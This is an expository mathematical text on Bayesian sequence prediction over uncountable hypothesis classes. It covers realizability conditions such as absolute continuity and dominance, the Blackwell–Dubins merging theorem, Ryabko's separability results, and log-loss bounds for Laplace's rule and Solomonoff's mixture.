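Yan and colleagues argue that the paradox doesn't threaten Bayesian inference, because data are always values of some specified variable. This is right about data, but people who design hypothesis classes also impose conditions of probability zero. Suppose a prior makes the biases of two coins independent and uniform, and we then assume the biases are equal. If we condition on their difference being 0, the shared bias θ is uniform and the first flip lands heads with probability 1/2. If we condition on their ratio being 1, larger biases become more likely, because a given relative error allows a larger absolute difference when the biases are large. The density of θ is then 2θ, and the probability of heads is 2/3. Trésor and Lukashchuk show the same disagreement for two normally distributed quantities. An author who restricts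 a continuous prior to a subclass of probability zero therefore has to state the new prior.

### Uncountable hypothesis classes

Any prior gives positive weight to at most countably many hypotheses. At most n hypotheses can have weight 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would have a total weight above 1. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so we can list all the hypotheses with positive weight by writing down those with weight at least 1, then those with weight at least 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

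In an uncountable class, all the other hypotheses have weight zero. For them ln(1/w) is infinite, so the error bound from the previous section is also infinite and gives no guarantee. The predictor may still do well, as Laplace's rule does, but a proof has to use something other than the weight of the true hypothesis.

A continuous prior also needs a technical condition that a countable class meets automatically. The mixture is now an integral,

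ξ(x) = ∫ P(x) w(dP), taken over the class,

where w gives probabilities to sets of hypotheses instead of to single ones. For this to make sense, w must give a probability to sets such as "all laws P with P(101) below 0.3", for every string and every threshold. The class itself must also be *measurable*, meaning that it is one of the sets to which w can give a probability. Otherwise, "the true law is in the class" has no prior probability and we can't restrict the prior to the class.

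Giuseppe Vitali constructed a set that has no probability in this sense. Joining the ends of the interval of possible biases makes a circle. Two biases belong to the same group if they differ by a rational number, and Vitali's set V contains exactly one bias from each group. Rotating V by every rational fraction of a turn gives countably many non-overlapping copies that together cover the circle. Under the uniform prior, all copies would have the same probability, and their probabilities would have to sum to 1. But the sum would be 0 if that shared probability were 0, and infinite if it were positive. A uniform prior therefore can't be restricted to the class of coins with biases in V.

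Such classes are unlikely to arise by accident. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, emphasizes that Vitali's argument depends on the axiom of choice, which lets us pick from every group without a rule. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that, with a weaker form of the axiom and a mild assumption about very large infinite sets, it is consistent for every set of real numbers to be measurable. Li concludes that an agent may ignore non-measurable sets, since no experiment could check whether a spinner had landed in one. For a family of laws with finitely many real parameters, it is usually enough to check that the parameters range over an interval or a similarly simple set and that each string's probability varies continuously with them, as rʰ(1−r)ᵏ does for a coin. Ryabko's countable mixtures do not need the measurability condition.

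### Must every possible hypothesis have positive probability?

Philosophers call a probability function *regular* if it gives every possibility a positive probability. By the counting argument, no real-valued prior is regular on an uncountable class. Those who want to keep regularity can allow probabilities to be *infinitesimal*, meaning greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The counting argument doesn't apply to infinitesimals. Li lists their use among the extensively discussed questions about rational belief.

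Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals can't preserve regularity even for coin flips. Let p be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every flip from the first onwards. Heads on every flip from the second onwards is the same kind of event, starting one flip later, so its probability should also be p. The first event also requires heads on the first flip, which has probability 1/2, so p = p/2 and p must be zero. A defender of infinitesimals can deny that the two events must have equal probability, since one is strictly contained in the other. Either way, an infinitesimal weight doesn't give a useful error bound. If w is smaller than every 1/n, ln(1/w) is larger than every finite number, so the bound is as uninformative as it is for w = 0.

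Bruno de Finetti wanted to weaken additivity instead. He thought we should be able to imagine a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, which countable additivity forbids for the same reason that Vitali's set has no probability. If probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events, every ticket can have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1. But finite additivity doesn't make regularity possible on an uncountable class, because the counting argument adds only finitely many weights at a time. It also permits a prior that gives every member of a countable class weight zero, and such a prior has no grain of truth even though a countable class allows one.

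Giving up countable additivity has further drawbacks. *Beyond finite additivity* describes it as indispensable for theorems that hold "with probability one", such as the strong law of large numbers, but leaves open whether we should adopt it. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2025) discusses two concerns of those who resist countable additivity. The first is that only finitely additive probabilities exist in some settings, and the second is that the reasons for countable additivity also apply to uncountable collections. The second concern is serious for anyone with a continuous prior. If probabilities also had to add up over uncountable collections, the uniform prior over biases would be impossible, because it gives each individual bias probability zero.

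A computability argument favours countable additivity. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2024 preprint) states the theorem as "There is no computable merely finitely additive probability measure on a countably generated algebra." Here "merely" means that countable additivity fails, and an algebra is countably generated if we can build its events from a countable list. This wording is too general, as a counterexample shows. The sets of natural numbers that are finite or leave out only finitely many numbers form a countably generated algebra. Assigning probability 0 to the finite sets and 1 to the others gives a merely finitely additive measure, since each single number has probability 0 but all of them together have probability 1. A program can easily compute this measure if it receives each set as a finite description.

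The result does hold for a probability on all sets of natural numbers if the program receives a set as an endless list of yes-or-no answers about whether 1, 2, 3 and so on belong to it. To estimate the set's probability to any given accuracy, the program must stop after reading finitely many answers. Those answers always fit both a finite set, which has probability 0 in de Finetti's lottery, and a set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, which has probability 1, so the program can't give an estimate close to both probabilities.

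Lopez-Wild infers that the coherent beliefs of agents with bounded computing power must be countably additive. This is a good reason to assume countable additivity when modelling such agents. The argument is weaker in the theory of AIXI, where the ideal predictor is itself incomputable, so a prior can't be ruled out just for being incomputable. For finite alphabets, Howard's theorem is a simpler defence of that assumption, since the probabilities of finite strings already fit a countably additive law.

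Most statisticians give up regularity and keep both real numbers and countable additivity. Under a uniform prior, a bias of exactly 0.6 is possible even though its probability is zero. A realizability assumption for such a prior can require absolute continuity rather than positive weight on the true law, meaning that every event with positive probability under the true law also has positive probability under the mixture.

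## Stating realizability when no hypothesis has positive weight

A proof that uses a continuous prior has to connect the prior to the true law μ without requiring μ to have positive weight. The table lists the usual conditions for doing this, given a class M, a prior w and its mixture ξ. The last column applies each condition to a coin of bias 0.6 and the uniform prior over biases.

| Assumption | Formula | Does it hold for the 0.6 coin? |
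|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | w(μ) > 0 | No |
| Dominance | for some c > 0, ξ(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every finite string x | No |
| Bounded log loss | for some C, Lₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ C for every n | No |
| Absolute continuity | μ(A) = 0 for every event A with ξ(A) = 0 | No |
| Positive weight near the truth | w({P : d(P, μ) < ε}) > 0 for every ε > 0 | Yes, if d is the difference in bias |
| Random truth | nature draws μ from w | Only if a uniform draw produced the coin |
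| Membership | μ ∈ M | Yes |

From positive weight down to absolute continuity, each assumption is strictly stronger than the next. The remaining three don't continue this order, and how they relate to absolute continuity depends on the class and the distance d.

### From positive weight to absolute continuity

If a mixture gives the true hypothesis positive weight, it dominates that hypothesis with some constant c > 0, and dominance bounds the log loss by ln(1/c). Dominance doesn't require positive weight, since the three-coin mixture dominates the lottery between the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin without giving that lottery positive weight.

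An example from Leike has bounded expected log loss without dominance. The true coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails and is fair from then on, while the predictor always forecasts 0.5. The predictor gives a run of n heads only (3/4)ⁿ times its true probability, so no positive constant c satisfies dominance for every string. Its expected loss is 0.082 bits per flip up to and including the first tails, and zero afterwards. The first tails comes on the third flip on average, so the expected total loss is about 0.25 bits. A proof that needs only finite expected loss can therefore cover more laws by assuming that instead of dominance.

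Bounded log loss implies absolute continuity. Suppose an event A had probability zero under ξ and probability α > 0 under μ. We could approximate A by events that depend on finitely many observations. Their probabilities q under ξ would shrink to zero, while their probabilities under μ would stay close to α. The log loss would then be at least about α log₂(1/q) − 1 bits, which grows without limit as q shrinks.

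Absolute continuity does not imply bounded log loss or dominance. Let hypothesis k give probability 1 to the sequence whose only 1 is at position k, and let its prior weight be 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the true law gives that sequence probability 6/(π²k²). Every event with positive probability under the true law contains at least one of these sequences, and the mixture gives each of them positive probability, so the true law is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture. But the mixture gives the kth sequence only 2⁻ᵏπ²k²/6 times its true probability. This ratio is 0.16 at k = 10 and 0.0006 at k = 20, and it goes to zero as k grows, so dominance fails.

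In this example, the mixture's forecast for a 1 stays at 0.5 until the 1 appears. The true probability is 0.61 at the first step, 0.39 at the second and about 0.01 after a hundred 0s. The forecast is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 at every step until the 1 appears, and exactly right afterwards. The 1 eventually appears with probability 1, so the number of large errors is finite with probability 1. But the average waiting time is infinite, so the expected number of large errors is infinite, as is the expected log loss. Weakening dominance to absolute continuity in a theorem therefore loses the error bounds of the form ln(1/w).

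Leike shows how to check these conditions with the ratio Yₙ = ξ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ). Dominance requires that Yₙ never fall below a fixed positive number on any string that μ can produce. Absolute continuity requires only that, with probability 1 under μ, Yₙ does not go to zero. For a fair coin and the uniform prior, Yₙ is 0.12 after 50 heads in 100 flips and 0.013 after 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips. It tends to zero, so absolute continuity fails.

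Absolute continuity is much stronger than *local* absolute continuity, which requires only that ξ(x) > 0 for every finite string x with μ(x) > 0. The local condition ensures only that the agent never has to condition on an observation to which it gave probability zero. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 satisfies it for every law μ, yet never learns anything. The 0.5 coin and the 0.8 coin also satisfy it with respect to each other, even though the long-run fraction of heads is almost surely 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. A proof of absolute continuity therefore has to deal with events that depend on the whole infinite sequence.

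### Where the truth lies relative to the prior

The requirement of positive weight near the truth depends on the choice of distance d. Suppose d is total variation over infinite sequences. If μ(A) = ε > 0, every law within ε/2 of μ gives A a probability above ε/2. The requirement gives these laws positive total weight, so ξ(A) > 0, and μ is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. But any two coins with different biases are at distance 1, so the only coin close to the 0.6 coin is itself, and the requirement reduces to positive weight on the truth.

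If d is the difference in bias, every prior with a positive density around 0.6 meets the requirement, but absolute continuity no longer follows. Distances of this kind can support guarantees about the next observation, and Schwartz's theorem on Bayesian consistency uses one based on Kullback-Leibler divergence. The statement "μ is in the support of the prior" is therefore incomplete without the distance that defines the support.

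Absolute continuity doesn't imply positive weight near the truth either. In the two-coin lottery example, the three-coin mixture dominates the true law, but none of the three coins is close to it. A prior can also put positive weight near the truth when the truth is outside the class. For example, if the class consists of the coins with rational bias and each has positive weight, the prior puts positive weight arbitrarily close to any coin with an irrational bias.

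Under the random-truth assumption, μ is a random draw from w, and the data are then a random draw from μ. Averaged over both draws, a string x has probability ξ(x), so the agent's forecasts are the correct probabilities for anyone who has seen only the data. Theorems that rely on this assumption, such as Doob's, can fail for a set of hypotheses with total prior weight zero. Under a uniform prior over coin biases, the set of all rational biases has weight zero, so an exactly fair coin could be an exception.

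Drawing the true hypothesis at random does not guarantee absolute continuity. If a coin's bias is drawn uniformly, then whatever its value, the distribution of the coin's flips is not absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform mixture over biases.

Assuming that μ ∈ M places no condition on the prior. Suppose the class contains coins of every bias, but the prior is uniform on biases between 0.5 and 1. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 belongs to the class, yet the forecast probability of heads converges to 0.5 instead of 0.3. A theorem that assumes only μ ∈ M about the environment therefore needs either a specific prior or a condition on the prior.

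### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then with probability 1 under μ,

sup |μ(A | x₁…xₙ) − ξ(A | x₁…xₙ)| → 0, taken over all events A.

This is learning in total variation, also called strong merging. The theorem applies to any two laws, however strongly their observations depend on the past. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) points out that, unlike many consistency theorems, this theorem does not assume independence or stationarity, or require the hypotheses to be distinguishable from each other.

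The proof follows the ratio fₙ = μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ), the reciprocal of Yₙ. Under absolute continuity, μ has a density f with respect to ξ, so we can calculate μ(A) by averaging f over A under ξ. As Leike notes, fₙ converges to f. After n observations, the conditional probability of A under μ is the conditional average of f/fₙ over A under ξ. It follows that

|μ(A | past) − ξ(A | past)| ≤ E[ |f/fₙ − 1| given the past ],

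where E is the expectation under ξ. The right-hand side doesn't depend on A, so one bound covers all events.

It remains to show that the bound goes to zero. For any fixed earlier time m, the distance |f − fₙ| is at most |f − f_m| + |f_m − fₙ|. As n grows, the conditional expectation of this sum approaches 2|f − f_m|, which is as small as we like for large enough m. The bound still goes to zero after dividing by fₙ, because the limit f is positive with probability 1 under μ. Informally, once the ratio has almost settled, later events can't change it much, so the two laws must agree about nearly everything still to come.

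The theorem covers generalizations about infinitely many cases. If all ravens are black with probability 1 under μ, and μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, the agent's probability that every future raven is black goes to 1. A uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens violates absolute continuity when all ravens are black, so this probability stays at zero.

Economists often describe the theorem in terms of two people. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that two agents with different priors who agree on which events have probability zero will eventually give similar probabilities to all future events. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that one-sided absolute continuity gives convergence with probability 1 under one person's law, and mutual absolute continuity gives it under both. A learner needs only the one-sided version. For example, the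 three-coin mixture merges with the 0.8 coin even though it gives positive probability to sequences that the 0.8 coin almost never produces.

In the two-person reading, μ is a person's opinion, and the theorem describes what that person expects. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls absolute continuity very natural, or even unavoidable, under this Bayesian interpretation, but restrictive and less natural in its own setting. The same caution about assuming absolute continuity seems right when μ is the law of nature, because nobody can check which events have probability zero under that law in the way that two people can compare which events they consider impossible.

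Absolute continuity is also useful in proofs because it transfers statements from the mixture to the truth. Anything that happens with probability 1 under ξ also happens with probability 1 under μ, because events with probability zero under ξ have probability zero under μ. For example, posterior weights converge with probability 1 under ξ, so they do under μ too. Leike uses this transfer to limit the number of wrong guesses by a learner who always guesses the most probable symbol under ξ. In his proof, the learner bets against someone who knows μ whenever their guesses differ. Under ξ, each bet is fair or favourable to the learner, so the learner's losses are no worse than those of a random walk. The square root of the learner's number of errors therefore exceeds the square root of the opponent's by at most a multiple of √(log log n). Under dominance, the corresponding difference for expected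 errors is at most a constant. On binary data where μ's forecasts stay at least a fixed distance from 0.5, the number of extra errors is finite with probability 1.

The theorem depends on countable additivity. The previous section described a finitely additive law F that makes each symbol 0 with probability 1 but gives the all-0s sequence probability zero. Let D be the countably additive law that always produces 0s, and let ξ be the equal mixture of F and D. F has weight one half in ξ, so it would count as realizable under the strongest assumption in the table. But F and D both give every finite run of 0s probability 1, so observing 0s never changes their weights. After any such run, ξ still gives the all-0s sequence probability 0.5, while F gives it zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) characterizes the opinions for which Blackwell and Dubins's conclusion holds in the finitely additive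 setting.

### The converse and the zero-one law

Kalai and Lehrer (1992) extended Blackwell and Dubins's work to study convergence to equilibrium in infinite games and dynamic economies. They showed that absolute continuity is also necessary, so the predictions of all future events converge exactly when it holds. If it fails, some event A has ξ(A) = 0 and μ(A) > 0. The mixture's conditional probability of A stays at zero whatever the data, but when the sequence lies in A, the conditional probability under μ goes to 1 as data accumulate. The distance between the two conditional laws therefore goes to 1 with probability at least μ(A).

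The converse requires local absolute continuity. Consider a predictor that forecasts heads with certainty until the first tails, and 0.5 from then on. If the coin is fair, the predictor's forecasts are perfect after the first tails, but their product gives probability zero to every string that contains a tails. The fair coin therefore isn't absolutely continuous with respect to the predictor's law. A Bayesian mixture can't recover in this way because Bayes' rule is undefined after an observation of probability zero. Methods that change hypotheses can recover, such as minimum description length, which forecasts with the single hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Leike notes that its forecasts converge in total variation to the true law whenever that law belongs to a countable class, even though they can violate local absolute continuity.

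Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*, proved a zero-one law: for any two probability measures μ and ρ, the total variation distance between their conditional predictions converges to either 0 or 1, with probability 1 under μ. The proof splits μ into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ and a part concentrated on a set of sequences to which ρ gives probability zero. On sequences from the first part, the distance goes to 0 by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. On sequences from the second, ρ's conditional probability of that set stays at zero, and the distance goes to 1.

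Both limits can occur under the same law. Suppose a fair toss chooses between the 0.8 coin and a 0.6 coin, and a learner uses the three-coin mixture. If the toss selects the 0.8 coin, the distance goes to 0. If it selects the 0.6 coin, the distance goes to 1. Replacing the fair coin in the class with one of bias 0.6001 would make the next-flip forecasts almost right, but the distance would still go to 1, because total variation over the infinite future is 1 between any two coins with different biases.

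### Coins of unknown bias

Let T_p be the event that the fraction of heads tends to p. By the law of large numbers, T_p has probability 1 under the coin with bias p and probability 0 under every other coin. Two laws are *mutually singular* when some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other, so the laws of any two coins with different biases are mutually singular.

To learn every coin in total variation, a predictor would have to give every event T_p positive probability. But these events don't overlap, so by the counting argument from the previous section, a predictor can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. Ryabko concludes that no predictor, Bayesian or otherwise, learns all coins in total variation. The uniform prior fails on every coin, since ξ(T_p) = 0 for every p, and the total variation distance is 1 from the first flip onwards. A prior with positive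 weight on each rational bias learns exactly the coins with those biases.

The events T_p concern the infinite future, so no experiment could check them, but the failure also affects bets that do get settled. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 flips. The fraction of heads in the next million flips will almost certainly be between 0.49 and 0.51, but the agent with the uniform prior gives this a probability of only about 0.16, because a bias well outside this range is still plausible. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the agent gives the same range about 0.95 for the next million flips. But it gives only about 0.31 to a fraction between 0.498 and 0.502, which is also almost certain. However much data the agent has, it is badly wrong about some longer stretch of future flips.

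This matters to an agent whose rewards depend on such long-run totals, and much less to one that looks only a few flips ahead. Ryabko considers total variation too strong a criterion for perhaps most practical applications. But with this criterion, one can say exactly which classes a single predictor can learn.

### Which classes a single predictor can cover

A class is *separable* in total variation if it has a countable subset whose members come arbitrarily close to every law in the class. Ryabko proves that some predictor learns every member of a class in total variation exactly when the class is separable. When it is, any mixture with positive weight on each member of such a subset learns the whole class in this way.

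One direction repeats the argument about weight near the truth. If μ(A) = ε > 0, some law ν in the countable subset lies within ε/2 of μ, so ν(A) ≥ ε/2. If the mixture ξ gives ν weight v > 0, then ξ(A) ≥ vε/2 > 0. In the other direction, if a predictor ρ learns every member, each member has a density with respect to ρ. The countably many functions that take finitely many rational values on simple sets can approximate all such densities.

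If a coin's first flip lands heads with probability r and all later flips are fair, the total variation distance between two of its possible laws is the difference between their values of r. There are uncountably many such laws, but those with rational r come arbitrarily close to all of them. For an ordinary coin, r affects every flip, so the laws for any two different biases are at distance 1, and no countable subset comes close to all of them. A continuous parameter therefore prevents learning in total variation when infinite data would reveal it exactly, as with an ordinary coin's bias, but not when it affects only finitely many observations.

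The single-1 sequences provide a larger separable class. The position of the 1 can have any probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, … that sum to 1, which gives uncountably many laws. The mixture with weights 2⁻ᵏ covers all of them but dominates only some.

Ryabko also constructs the countable mixture. Given a predictor ρ that covers the class, each member has a set of sequences on which its density is positive. The construction first chooses a member whose set has nearly the largest probability under ρ, then repeatedly chooses a member whose set adds nearly the most probability to what the earlier sets cover. The added amounts sum to at most 1, so they shrink to zero, and no member's set can have a part with positive probability outside the chosen sets.

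For a separable class M, "μ belongs to M" is a sufficient realizability assumption if the prior puts positive weight on a suitable countable subset, even if μ itself has weight zero. A class is not separable if uncountably many of its members are mutually singular, as the coins are.

Under total variation, the realizable and non-realizable problems also coincide, because a predictor that learns every member of the class does at least as well as the best member on data from any law. By the zero-one law, a member's distance to the law that generated the data converges to 0 or 1. If a member covers that law, the predictor covers the member and therefore the law too. If no member covers it, the predictor has no successful member to match. This equivalence doesn't hold for log loss.

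### Weak merging

Kalai and Lehrer also studied a weaker kind of learning. A predictor ξ *weakly merges* with μ if, for every fixed number d, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the next d observations goes to zero with probability 1 under μ. Checking d = 1 is enough, because the probability of the next d observations is a product of d one-step forecasts. On binary data, weak merging means that ξ's probability that the next bit is 1 converges to μ's.

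Laplace's rule weakly merges with every coin, since its forecasts converge to the bias. Enough data make the forecasts accurate over any fixed horizon, but however much data there is, they are inaccurate over a sufficiently long one. The rule therefore does not converge in total variation over all events, which would require one amount of data that works for all horizons.

If μ and ξ are laws on binary sequences that give every finite string positive probability, then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their one-step forecasts have a finite sum with probability 1 under μ. This criterion shows how fast the forecasts must improve for weak merging to become strong. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) derive it from a theorem by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability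 measures*.

Suppose we always forecast 0.5 while the true probability of heads on flip t is 0.5 + 0.3/t. The squared Hellinger distance on flip t is close to the squared error, 0.09/t². The sum over all flips is finite, so the forecasts merge strongly. If the true probability is 0.5 + 0.3/√t instead, the error still goes to zero and the forecasts merge weakly. But the squared errors, 0.09/t, have an infinite sum, so absolute continuity fails. It also fails for Laplace's rule, because the rule's typical error after n flips is proportional to 1/√n.

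Convergence "with probability 1" can fail on an unspecified set of sequences, so Huttegger and colleagues also ask on which individual sequences forecasts converge. They consider a computable true law μ and computable predictors, all of which give every string positive probability. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. They prove that these are exactly the sequences on which the one-step Kullback-Leibler divergences have a finite sum for every such predictor with bounded expected log loss. The forecasts of these predictors therefore converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. The result doesn't extend to Solomonoff's incomputable mixture, whose forecasts can fail to converge on some of these sequences. Nobody has yet identified exactly the sequences on which the mixture's forecasts converge.

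Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, weakened the requirement further, to almost weak merging. The one-step distance may be large at some times, as long as its average over time goes to zero. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and a predictor forecasts this with certainty except on flips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it forecasts 0.5. The predictor never stops making large errors, so it doesn't weakly merge. But it makes them on only ten of the first thousand flips, so its average error over all thousand is 0.005.

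A sufficient condition for almost weak merging is *weak dominance*, which requires that, with probability 1 under μ,

(1/n) log [ξ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ)] → 0.

Under weak dominance, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true probability may go to zero, but not exponentially fast. In the example with the doubling flips, the predictor gives the first n heads a probability of at least 1/(2n), which falls slowly enough to meet this condition. Absolute continuity implies weak dominance, which in turn implies local absolute continuity. According to Leike, the speed prior merges almost weakly with every law whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

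## Predicting the next observation over an uncountable class

Laplace's rule gives increasingly accurate probabilities for the next flip of a coin with any bias, even though no predictor learns every bias in total variation. An agent that only needs to predict the next observation can therefore use an uncountable class. On a countable class, its total log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. On an uncountable class, this excess usually grows without bound, but it can grow slowly enough that the average excess per observation goes to zero.

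### The weight of a neighbourhood

The bound for a countable class comes from keeping one term of the mixture, w · μ(x), and dropping the rest. Under a continuous prior that term is zero, so we keep a whole set N of hypotheses near μ instead. Let w(N) be the prior weight of the set and P_N the average of its members under the prior. For every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(N) · P_N(x), and therefore Lₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(N)) + Lₙ(μ, P_N).

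Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of an average of laws is at most the average of their losses. If every member of N loses at most r nats per observation on data from μ, then

Lₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(N)) + n · r.

For a fixed neighbourhood N, the term ln(1/w(N)) stays constant as n grows, while n · r increases because the hypotheses in N can be slightly wrong. If μ itself has positive weight, we can take N = {μ}. Then r = 0, and we recover the earlier bound.

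When a coin has bias p, a hypothesis with bias q loses

h(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−q)]

nats per flip. For a fair coin this is close to 2(q − 0.5)². Suppose the prior is uniform, the coin is fair, and N contains the biases from 0.4 to 0.6. This set has weight 0.2, so the fixed charge is 1.61 nats, and no member loses more than 0.0204 nats per flip. The bound after 1,000 flips is 22.0 nats. Narrowing N to the biases between 0.49 and 0.51 raises the charge to 3.91 nats but cuts the running cost to 0.0002, and the bound falls to 4.1 nats. After a million flips, however, the narrower set gives a bound of 204 nats, and we would do better with a narrower set still.

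The set N is used only in the proof, not by the predictor, so we can choose a different N for each n. For the fair coin, the best N is roughly the set of all biases within 1/(2√n) of one half. Its weight is 1/√n, which contributes ½ ln n nats, and the per-flip loss adds up to about half a nat over the n flips. The total is ½ ln n + ½, or 3.95 nats after 1,000 flips and 7.41 after a million.

We don't need to tune N if we only want to prove that the average loss goes to zero. If we divide the bound by n, the fixed term goes to zero as n grows, and r remains. The average loss therefore goes to zero if, for every r > 0, the prior gives positive weight to the hypotheses whose long-run loss per observation is below r. This is the assumption of positive weight near the truth, with distance measured by the loss rate.

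### Laplace's rule on a fair coin

For Laplace's rule we can calculate the loss itself. The uniform mixture makes every number of heads from 0 to n equally likely and treats all strings with the same number of heads alike. It therefore gives a string with k heads the probability

ξ(x) = 1 / [(n+1) · C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of strings of length n with k heads. A fair coin gives every string probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

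Lₙ = ln(n+1) + E ln [C(n, k) / 2ⁿ].

The fraction C(n, k)/2ⁿ is the probability of getting k heads from a fair coin. For large n, the bell curve approximates it as √(2/(πn)) · exp[−2(k − n/2)²/n]. The variance of k is n/4, so the expected exponent is −½. Adding the pieces gives

Lₙ ≈ ln n − ½ ln n + ½ ln(2/π) − ½ ≈ ½ ln n − 0.73.

The total loss is 2.73 nats after 1,000 flips and 6.18 after a million. Each thousandfold increase in the number of flips adds another 3.45 nats, so the total has no upper limit. But the average loss per flip falls from 0.0027 nats to 0.000006.

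The total loss keeps growing because the data reduce the forecast error only slowly. After n flips, the expected squared error is about 1/(4n), which adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss on the next flip. These additions shrink to zero, but their sum grows like ½ ln n.

The consequences of the log-loss bound from the countable case also hold here, with a slowly growing quantity in place of the constant. Pinsker's inequality limits the expected number of forecasts that are wrong by more than 0.1 to 309 in the first million flips, and each further factor of a thousand adds at most 173. The effect on decisions is also small. If a coin has bias 0.8, someone who knows this and always guesses heads expects 200,000 wrong guesses in a million. By Hutter's decision bound, a learner who uses Laplace's rule expects at most about 3,200 more.

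### Families with several parameters

Many statistical models have more than one continuous parameter. A Markov chain with memory k, for example, makes the probability of the next symbol depend on the last k symbols, and on binary data it has one parameter for each of the 2ᵏ possible contexts. For d parameters, Hutter uses the same shrinking neighbourhood. After n observations, we can typically estimate a parameter to within about 1/√n, so the region of nearly indistinguishable hypotheses has a volume of about n^(−d/2). Under mild smoothness conditions this leads to

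Lₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(θ₀)) + (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ½ ln det J + a term that goes to zero.

Here θ₀ is the true parameter and w(θ₀) is the prior density there. J is the average Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the law changes as the parameters move. Hutter cites a 1990 paper by Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron for the result. For one coin, J = 1/(θ(1−θ)). When the coin is fair, J is 4 and the formula gives ½ ln n − 0.23. The true value is half a nat lower, which matches Clarke and Barron's exact asymptotic formula, where 2πe replaces 2π.

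The number of parameters matters far more than the shape of the prior. With memory 10, a binary Markov chain has 1,024 parameters, and the leading term (d/2) ln n comes to about 7,070 nats after a million symbols, or 0.007 per symbol. The prior density contributes only a constant. Hutter points out that a uniform prior on θ and a uniform prior on √θ are different priors, which is a problem for anyone who wants "uniform" to express ignorance. The effect on prediction is small. On a fair coin, the total loss is 0.35 nats higher with the prior that is uniform in √θ, however long the data.

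The smoothness conditions exclude some cases, such as a coin that always lands heads. Laplace's rule gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/(n+1), so its loss on this coin is ln(n+1), or 6.91 nats after 1,000 flips. This is about twice ½ ln n, because the true bias lies at the edge of the range, where the law changes more sharply. A prior with density proportional to √(det J) puts more weight near the edges. Hutter explains that this prior makes the bound equal for all parameters. José Bernardo arrived at it by minimizing the worst-case loss, and it often agrees with Harold Jeffreys's earlier proposal. Over 1,000 flips, this prior reduces the loss on the coin that always lands heads from 6.91 to 4.03 nats, but raises the loss on a fair coin from 2.73 to 3.18.

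No other predictor does much better on all coins at once. A mixture has the lowest possible average loss when the coins are weighted by its own prior. The mixture with Jeffreys's prior loses about ½ ln n − 0.27 on nearly every coin, so any other predictor, Bayesian or not, must lose at least about that much on some coin in this continuous family.

### How a countable class covers an uncountable one

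A neighbourhood can also consist of a single hypothesis that is close to the truth. Ryabko considers a mixture that gives positive weight w_q to every coin with a rational bias q. If the true bias p is irrational, the loss is still at most ln(1/w_q) + n · h(p, q) for every rational q. We can choose q as close to p as we like, so the average loss goes to zero.

Suppose the true bias is 1/√2 = 0.70710678…. Predicting with the hypothesis q = 0.7 adds only 0.12 nats of expected log loss over 1,000 flips, but about 120 nats over a million. The hypothesis q = 0.7071 adds almost nothing even over a million flips, though a prior that favours short descriptions gives it less weight. In general, n flips require a precision of about 1/√n, or ½ log₂ n binary digits. A program that contains m binary digits of q is about m bits long, apart from smaller terms, so its weight under Solomonoff's prior is roughly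 2⁻ᵐ. With m = ½ log₂ n, the added loss from this weight is again about ½ ln n nats, which is about ten bits for a million flips. If the bias has no short description, the agent needs more digits as n grows, so the loss keeps growing.

There is a quicker proof that Solomonoff's mixture predicts every coin. A program can calculate 1/[(n+1) · C(n, k)] exactly, so Laplace's mixture λ, which averages over uncountably many coins, is itself a single computable law. It therefore has a positive weight of 2^(−K(λ)) in Solomonoff's mixture M, and dominance gives, for any law μ, computable or not,

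Lₙ(μ, M) ≤ Lₙ(μ, λ) + K(λ) ln 2.

The constant in this kind of bound depends only on the prior weight of λ, not on the law that generates the data. Ryabko warns that readers may need time to get used to this. If the shortest program for λ is 200 bits long, the constant is 139 nats. For a coin with an uncomputable bias near one half, M then loses at most about 145 nats over the first million flips.

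The uncomputable bias could even have binary digits that record which programs halt. M never gives the true coin positive weight, but to predict the next flip it only has to match the observed frequency, which reveals about ten of the digits in a million flips. The loss still grows without limit for all but countably many biases, since M can give positive probability to at most countably many of the events T_p.

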